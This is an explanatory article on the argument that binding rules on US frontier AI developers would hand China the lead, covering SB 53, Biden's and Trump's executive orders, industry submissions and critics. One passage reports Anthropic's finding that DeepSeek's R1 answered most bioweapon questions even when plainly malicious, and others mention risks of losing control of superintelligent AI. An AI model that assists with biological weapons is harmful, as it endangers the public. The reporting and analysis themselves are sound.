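# The China race argument against binding rules on frontier AI developers

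## What does the race argument claim?

The China race argument is that binding rules on the US companies building the most advanced AI would slow those companies down, let China take the lead in the technology and so harm US national security. Its supporters conclude that the US government should drop such rules, block them or keep them voluntary. Banks have long used similar reasoning, warning that strict capital rules hand business to foreign rivals. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, surveyed the debate before the midterm elections and listed this as the main argument against AI regulation.

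President Donald Trump made the race argument in an executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that to win it, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order does not name China.

In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) rejects the argument but finds two separate claims in it. The first is that the United States will fall behind if it regulates and China does not. The second is that an American rule will achieve nothing, because the same harms will arise anyway. The second claim is easy to overlook, but the argument relies heavily on it. If it is false, a rule might be worth having even if it slowed US companies.

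### Developers, rules and the bodies that make them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California adopted one in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Both thresholds will become outdated, and the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, according to its *Transparency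 in Frontier AI Act* page.

A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. People who use the race argument often speak of "regulation" in general, but the proposed duties vary greatly in how much they would burden a developer.

Reporting requirements are among the lighter binding rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. SB 53 sets no technical safety standard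 and gives no official the power to approve a model before release. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, will impose broadly similar duties. The law firm Davis Polk summarizes them as disclosures, published risk documents and incident reports.

Requiring outside testing is stricter. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A bill from the following month would go further and let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Under a licensing system, a developer could not proceed until a regulator agreed. The United States regulates nuclear power this way, one of several precedents that Fu and Phillips-Robins discuss in *When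 Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025).

Liability, by contrast, usually makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Colorado's AI Act, as its legislature first passed it, would have made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by their systems. It also added documentation duties that apply before anyone uses the system, which Fu and Phillips-Robins consider a significant expansion.

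Which body makes a rule matters as much as what is in it. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can sign one quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and it cannot by itself cancel a state law. Trump's December 2025 order shows how far a president can go without Congress. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" laws and make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order also called for two federal commissions to look into standards or policies that might override state law, and for his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

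Passing that bill is the hard part. It has to pass both chambers of Congress and then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would have required incident reports and outside audits of advanced AI developers. After the November elections, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that stricter bills would also have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation.

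States can legislate in the meantime, and their laws apply to developers that operate in the state but are based elsewhere. But federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state rules on earlier technologies, it usually replaced them with a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private companies or people involved.

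### What counts as forbearance

Regulatory forbearance is a government's choice not to make, keep or enforce rules that it could impose. Its plainest form is repeal, as when Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Congress can also forbear by never voting on a bill, which has the same effect on developers as voting it down. The federal government can also stop the states from acting, for instance with a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not enforce AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium with no federal rule to replace most of the state laws it would have blocked, and the Senate defeated it.

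The last form is to replace a legal duty with a voluntary commitment. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government and warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine America's lead. A developer in a voluntary scheme may do everything a statute would have required, but it can stop without penalty.

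Some proposals, such as the Great American AI Act, are hard to classify. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, but would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Whether the bill amounts to forbearance depends on how the new federal duties compare with the state duties it would block. Its supporters can also defend it without mentioning China, by arguing that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones.

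Holding off on binding rules is only one way to compete with China. Export controls on advanced chips slow Chinese developers, while subsidies and faster permits help American companies build. The Trump administration uses several of these tools at once. Its *AI Action Plan* has separate pillars for infrastructure and for international diplomacy and security, and on July 23, 2025, Trump signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centers and to promote exports of American AI. CSIS's *Experts React* describes the export order as a way to reduce other countries' reliance on rivals' technology.

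None of these measures requires the government to give up a safety rule for AI models. Someone can believe that the race is real and that losing it would be terrible, and still want both tight chip controls and mandatory incident reports. To make the case against binding rules, supporters of the race argument therefore have to show both that the American lead matters and that safety rules are a significant part of what puts it at risk.

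### Abiri's three premises

Abiri, an opponent of the argument who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the most explicit breakdown of it. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and states it in strong terms: however much danger early oversight might avert, a country is safer if it gains a month on its rivals instead, so states should delay or weaken their rules until rivals can't catch up. He then lists three premises that must all be true for the argument to work.

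1. *Durable lead.* A temporary burst of speed without rules produces a long-lasting gap, one that rivals cannot quickly close or jump over.
2. *Low drag.* Measures such as licensing, disclosure and mandatory red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) cost enough time or money to matter in the race.
3. *Net security benefit.* Reaching the frontier first brings more security than rapid, lightly governed deployment takes away.

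The second label, "low drag", is confusing because it suggests that rules slow developers only a little, when the premise is that they slow them a lot. If the delay were small, removing the rules would gain almost nothing and the race argument would fail. "Delay premise" is a better name.

Abiri, who thinks all three premises are false, reconstructs them from speeches, hearings and company submissions, and calls them implicit. Some officials come close to stating one of them. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behavior does not fully match what people intend. That is nearly the third premise, though Hegseth was talking about the military's own use of AI, not about rules for the companies that build it.

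The reconstruction assumes more than a supporter needs to in two places. First, a supporter does not have to believe that a month of speed beats *any* reduction in risk, and can consistently oppose licensing but accept incident reports. Second, the lead does not have to last for many years, only long enough to use. Abiri concedes that if a single year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defense, the sacrifice "might prove rational".

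### The premises as a test

It helps to turn the premises into quantities, because a supporter and a critic can then disagree about something specific. Let L be the lead, in months, that US developers would have over Chinese ones without the rule. Let d be the relative delay: the months that the rule costs US developers, less the months that China's own rules cost Chinese developers. V(L) is the security value of a lead of L months, and R is the security loss that the rule would prevent. Forbearance is justified on security grounds only if

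V(L) − V(L − d) > R

The left side is the security the country loses when the rule shortens its lead. The delay premise concerns d, the durable lead premise affects how much a lead is worth, and the net security premise is the inequality itself.

In calculating d, a Chinese rule should be subtracted only if it accompanies the American one, through an agreement or by imitation. Chinese rules that would apply whatever Washington did are already part of L, since they are one reason the lead is as long as it is. Subtracting them again would understate the American rule's effect on the lead.

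All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the US lead is 8 months, each month of lead provides 10 units of security, and Congress is considering two rules. The first would require a license before each new model is released, delaying US developers by 5 months. China would respond with a rule that delays its own developers by 1 month, so d is 4. The second would require US developers to report incidents, delaying them by about a week, and China would not respond.

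| Invented rule | Relative delay (d) | Security lost through a shorter lead | Loss prevented (R) | Is forbearance justified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License before release | 4 months | 80 − 40 = 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Incident reports | 0.25 months | 80 − 77.5 = 2.5 | 10 | No |

On these numbers, the license is the rule to drop, even though it would prevent more harm than the reports would. The rival and the lead are the same for both rules, but the race justifies dropping only the license, because it is more burdensome. A general claim that regulation helps China is too broad to show which rule to drop.

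The result also depends on the shape of V. Suppose the first three months of a lead carry all its value, perhaps because defenders need that long to repair the software that a new model can break into. The license still leaves a lead of 4 months, so it doesn't reduce security and should stay. Suppose instead that a lead is worth 80 units if it reaches 8 months and nothing if it falls short. If the lead is only just 8 months, a week's delay loses all 80 units, which justifies forbearance even for incident reports. If the lead is 12 months, the same delay loses nothing. People who expect the first country past some threshold of AI capability to win everything have something like this second curve in mind, which explains why they might fight rules that look trivial to others.

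Both camps tend to compare totals when they should compare only the differences a rule would make. Supporters describe how bad a world led by China would be, which bears on the whole of V(L), but a given rule may shorten the lead by a few weeks. Critics describe everything that could go wrong with advanced AI, but R covers only the part that the rule would prevent. SB 53 targets incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Its R is how much published frameworks and prompt reports reduce the expected loss from such incidents, and that could be a small share of the danger.

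R also depends on where the harm comes from. An American rule does little to stop an attack that uses a Chinese model, so the claim that "the same harms will arise anyway" is strong for such attacks. It is much weaker for harms that American systems cause at home. Sunstein points out that AI companies can already face lawsuits for fraud, trespass or libel, and that it would be hard to defend suspending those laws until China adopts similar ones. He also notes that a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks might hold back the AI that would defend against them. In that case R shrinks, and might fall below zero.

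The sign of d is also disputable. Abiri argues that clear, well-designed rules can speed developers up by reducing uncertainty. If he is right about a particular rule, d is negative for that rule, the left side of the inequality is zero or less, and the security case against the rule fails as long as the rule prevents any harm.

Even a rule that fails the test by a wide margin may be worth keeping if the government can recover the lost time elsewhere. In the invented example, if faster data-center permits gave US developers back their 4 months, that would restore the 40 units of security, and the license would still prevent its 25.

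## Who makes the argument, and who rejects it?

American technology companies were warning Washington about Chinese competition several years before ChatGPT. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history from the AI policy news site Transformer, begins in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in government money that year, telling US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if Congress restricted American work on features such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

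In July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified there and sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive, an ordering Abiri later borrowed for his critique of the race argument. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee titled its hearing "Winning the AI Race". These were different committees under different parties, so the titles are weak evidence of a shift. But the second hearing did include an explicit case against regulation.

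### What supporters say

When Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced the 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as one of many politicians who reason this way.

Vice President JD Vance had made a similar case that February at an international AI summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025),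 a favorable account of the speech, quotes his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

Arbel and Tokson also quote a blunter remark by Vance, that if America paused AI development to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A pause is about the most restrictive rule possible, so the remark is a much weaker argument against requiring incident reports than against pausing.

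David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, came closest to the idea of relative delay. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. Whether China would do the same is the right question to ask of any rule. It is less clear that the order hamstrung anyone, since Arbel and Tokson describe its requirements for AI companies as basic safety reporting.

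The AI company OpenAI (2025) makes the fullest version of the argument. In March 2025, it told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that an authoritarian government can quickly direct data, energy, talent and money to its developers. It added that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. If so, even a law that treats all developers alike on paper will slow American developers more than Chinese ones. And if the contest decides whether democratic or authoritarian governments shape the technology, a small slowdown could matter a great deal.

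The enforcement point is the hardest for critics to answer. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it has little power over a lab in Hangzhou that posts an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Still, OpenAI described the direction of the effect but did not estimate its size.

Supporters also disagree about what winning would mean. For some, it means reaching AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that Altman and Amodei both tie the prospects of democracy to democratic countries getting there first. Sacks, by contrast, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and his White House colleague Sriram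 Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The first group measures success by months of technical lead and the second by market share, so a rule that delays a model by a few weeks might matter by the first measure but hardly at all by the second.

### What three developers asked for

OpenAI was responding to a public request for ideas on the administration's AI Action Plan. The request drew more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Google and Anthropic also submitted comments in March 2025, and the three companies wanted noticeably different things.

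| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws on frontier models | Preempt them | Preempt them | Not among its main aims |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Build the capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Chip exports | Stay strict on China, drop caps for friendly countries | Ease the burden on US cloud companies | Tighten, including for a chip made for sale to China |
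| Energy | Faster permits, tax credits, loans | Faster permits, grid reform | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| China as a reason | In all five groups of proposals | Only on patents | Mainly on testing and chips |

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share what they learned with the federal government in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Participants would also get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing before release. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant this.

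OpenAI used the same reasoning on copyright. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not rely on fair use. Copyright determines whether developers must pay for training data or ask permission to use it, which has little to do with safety. A company can say that almost any burden it wants to avoid would benefit China, so the claim is informative only if it comes with an estimate of how large the burden is.

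Google (2025) also asked for preemption but put much less emphasis on China. It spoke of a "global AI competition" and argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow development. It named China only when discussing patents, warning that foreign holders of wrongly granted US patents could use them to block American developers. Most of Google's requests did not depend on the race. For example, it justified its request for more electricity by citing projected demand from data centers.

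Anthropic (2025) believed in the race as firmly as OpenAI did and used it to argue for more government involvement. It tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. It also wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to make countries at high risk of chip smuggling sign agreements with Washington before hosting large data centers. It warned that authoritarian regimes were trying to attract American AI companies with cheap power, and gave examples from the Middle East.

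Nvidia, which sells the chips, also says it wants America to win, but it drew the opposite conclusion about export controls. It called them "misguided" and argued that the country wins by sharing its technology with the world, Transformer reports.

Google later changed its position on rules. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), it proposed an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, modeled on the bodies that police stockbrokers and the electricity grid. The regulator would write and enforce binding rules. It would also receive annual audits of each frontier developer and, before every major release, a formal statement that the developer had followed its own safety framework. Google said recent advances in AI's abilities in cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards. It still referred to "speed to market in a global race", so it evidently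 thought binding rules and the race could coexist.

Other supporters have changed their positions less. In August 2026, Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Critics who doubt the race, and critics who fear it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies frontier AI governance, denies that there is a race of the kind Washington describes. His 2025 paper on the subject is titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the people who promote the strong version of the story are almost all in the West.

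Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that most of the leaders' influential advisers doubt it is close. The government's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy, and they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They accept that there is a race to AGI, but they think it is between American companies.

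An article in Transformer makes the same case with more recent details. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore". Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the article's author wrote the research paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

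This is good evidence against the idea that Beijing is racing to build a superintelligent weapon, but it weakens the rest of the race argument less. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want AGI, as Transformer acknowledges, and a company can catch up without orders from its government. The case against an American rule depends on how close behind Chinese developers are, whatever they are aiming for. The evidence barely affects Sacks's version of the argument, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that China gains influence by promoting its open models around the world, which looks a lot like competing over whose technology the world uses.

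Arbel and Tokson deny that the race has a finish line. They think an American lead is worth having, as it is in any competitive industry. Policymakers should therefore, they argue, weigh the costs and benefits of each AI rule as they would for drugs or cars. They concede that AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting advantage, but they doubt that the improvement would compound fast enough.

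Autumn Dorsey, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, agrees that America is in an AI race with China and wants America to win. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that the winner will be the country whose people actually use AI. She writes that China's government can order its people to use it, but America has to persuade its people, and only 39% of Americans see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of Chinese. She cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. She concludes that Congress should pass federal standards before overriding state laws that conflict with them.

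In the inequality's terms, Dorsey is suggesting that a rule can have a negative delay. The evidence for that is thin. People who tell a survey that rules would make them trust AI more may not change what they do. Nor can compulsion explain why so many Chinese people *like* AI. American adoption also seems to have grown without the standards she wants. Dorsey put the share of businesses using AI at about 10%, and a year later *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported a Census Bureau figure of a quarter, although the two numbers may not be strictly comparable. Her argument works better for the rules she talks about most, which protect children from harmful chatbots, than for a requirement that developers report safety incidents to California, which will sway few people deciding whether to use a chatbot at work.

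Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the race itself is the danger. America might lose a race it had helped to start. Even before anyone won, the race could make war more likely by pushing governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leaving each side unsure which was stronger. Developers in a hurry could also lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence, which is partly why they don't want Washington to provoke it. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, raises a similar worry, which Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarizes as a fear that talk of an arms race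 could become self-fulfilling.

The threat of losing control won't persuade someone like Krishnan, who doesn't expect AGI soon, but it is a serious problem for supporters who do. If a system is powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance over every other country, they need to explain why the owner could control it and why fewer safety rules would make that easier.

According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson thinks the rivalry with China largely explains why Washington has left competition among American AI companies unregulated. He considers an agreement with China necessary to bring that competition under control. If he is right, critics who want strong American rules should put much of their effort into diplomacy.

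### Neither party owns the argument

Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warning that an America trailing China in AI would "fall behind everywhere". The Biden administration made keeping ahead of China a central aim of its AI policy and pursued it with chip controls, while also requiring safety reports from American developers. Among Republicans, Cruz and the White House want light rules, but Dorsey wrote for one of the country's most influential conservative institutions and could point to the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium.

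Voters seem closer to Dorsey than to Cruz. Dorsey cites a poll from late 2025 in which 57% opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill and 19% supported it, with opposition in every age and income group. But the poll was about preemption, and people may dislike that while still worrying about China.

### Money and motives

Companies that would have to obey the rules have paid for much of the campaign against them. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). By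 spring 2026 it had raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favor the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one focused on California.

Some of the argument's best-known advocates also had money at stake. Sacks was an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which had a $249 million Defense Department deal, and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

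All of these details come from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation has also funded research groups that pressed for chip controls and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. Transformer discloses this. Anyone who rejects the race argument because of who pays for it would have to be just as suspicious of its critics.

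OpenAI benefits if Congress believes that state laws help China, whether or not they do. It would probably make the claim in either case, so hearing it from OpenAI should barely change anyone's mind. For the same reason, OpenAI's interest in the claim justifies checking it but is not evidence that it is false.

Statements against the speaker's own interests are more informative. Anthropic's support for required testing counts for more than its support for chip controls, because testing would burden Anthropic, while chip controls mostly burden Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Some caution is still warranted, because a large developer can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't.

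OpenAI's point about enforcement deserves to be checked against the facts, which don't depend on who paid for the advertisements. Anyone can read a state law to see which developers it covers, find out whether Chinese companies do enough business in that state to fall under it, and ask how many weeks of work it adds for those that do.

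## How was it used in federal policy in 2025?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, was the main federal attempt to make frontier AI developers report on the safety of their models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and a week later his AI adviser used the race argument to defend the revocation. The strength of that defense depends partly on how much the order required of developers.

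### What Biden's order required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and the reporting duties for developers take up less than one page. Biden told the secretary of commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defense, to demand information from any company building or planning to build a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons.

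Each company had to report its training plans and how it protected training against attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests and what it had done to make the model safer.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity, whether or not they were training anything. A cluster counted if its machines shared a fast network in one data center and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster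 would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

These provisions gave no official the power to stop a training run or delay a release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company only had to report the tests it had chosen to run.

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. NIST had to write safety guidelines, the Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats, and the Treasury had to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. AGORA classifies the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as applying primarily to the government.

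One of these instructions did point toward heavier regulation. Biden told officials to take steps to require owners and operators of critical infrastructure to follow safety guidelines based on NIST's work. This mandate would have applied mainly to companies that use AI, but it partly supports the later complaint that the order was a first step.

The Commerce Department collected its first reports through a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The department also proposed to count only clusters with a network three times as fast as Biden's order had specified, according to Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when AGORA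 copied it for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The department used foreign competition to justify the reports. It argued that governments around the world were building advanced models into their defenses, and that American arms makers would have to do the same "to remain internationally competitive". It said that to help them, officials needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. Less than five months later, the Trump administration cited foreign competition as a reason to stop asking for this information.

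### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He cited diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", which he said had overburdened businesses with regulation. He gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China.

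Three days later, Trump signed an order about AI alone, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump wrote that to stay ahead, the country had to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to produce an action plan within 180 days and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that any actions that hindered the new policy could be suspended or rescinded.

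The complaint about burdens on industry is more explicit in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It accuses Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological leadership, and it presents the revocation as a promise kept. Neither the order nor the fact sheet names China.

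"Dominance" implies a rival, and most readers in Washington would have thought of China. But the race argument also depends on the claim that American rules would help China catch up, which had not yet appeared in these official texts.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, the same day Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later, alarm about DeepSeek wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks, and Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". Sacks made the race argument in a post on January 27, saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies. He asked whether China would do the same and answered "Obviously not", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He was wrong, or at least far too confident. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noted that China had recently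 adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

DeepSeek's success can't have caused the revocation, because Trump had already promised it and signed it a week before the market reacted. Sacks also didn't identify any model that Biden's order had delayed. On January 28 he told Fox News that R1 was roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier, and that the American lead was three to six months, according to Starkville Daily News' *There is a 'wake-up call' for US to be the leader*. OpenAI had released o1 while Biden's order was in force. The lead might have been longer without the order, but one survey and a proposal for quarterly reports seem unlikely to have delayed developers' research by months.

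In July 2026, after the release of another strong Chinese model, Sacks again warned that American regulation could give Chinese developers an opening, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

### The Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In its introduction, Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. They said the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is close to Sacks's idea that victory is measured by market share.

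Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) and AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) both described the plan as an effort to beat China. The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or its importance.

The introduction's case against AI rules is less about China than one would expect. It quotes Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology. Neither reason depends on competition with China. The introduction says Trump rescinded Biden's actions on day one for these reasons, although Vance gave the speech three weeks later.

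The section on "red tape" says that American companies must be free of it for the country to keep its global lead. It says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a milder and more accurate description than the January fact sheet's claim that the order had already established burdensome requirements.

The White House then told the president's science office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back, and told the budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Officials were also to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, along with its final orders and settlements, and try to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

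Two more instructions concerned the states. Agencies that fund AI-related work were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to look into whether state AI laws interfered with its own powers. The White House promised to respect states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation" but did not explain which laws would qualify. Trump's December 2025 order went much further against state laws.

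The full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA does mention China by name, but on other subjects: censorship in Chinese models, Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards, and electricity. The plan complains that the United States has barely expanded its energy capacity since the 1970s, whereas China "has rapidly built out their grid". This comparison with a rival supports faster permits for power plants and data centers, but it has no bearing on whether a developer should report its safety tests.

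One passage in the plan supports the case for rules. It says the bottleneck is often slow adoption, particularly in large organizations, and that the causes include distrust, complex regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." Dorsey, the Heritage Foundation critic of unregulated AI, would agree with this diagnosis, but she wants laws, while the White House prescribed test programs and national standards.

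The plan also has a substantial safety agenda. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, was to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, "in partnership with" their developers. The White House saw the American lead as a reason to test American models, because foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangers. The plan called for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

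For biosecurity, the White House plan would require institutions with federal research funding to get synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that screen both their orders and their customers. It calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Officials evidently thought a promise was too weak a safeguard for laboratories, but they relied on cooperation for tests of frontier models.

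The plan also called for stricter export controls. It proposed using location features on advanced chips to check that they had not reached countries of concern, and adding controls on components of chipmaking machines. The United States would press allies to adopt similar controls, using tariffs if necessary.

### China and the other motives

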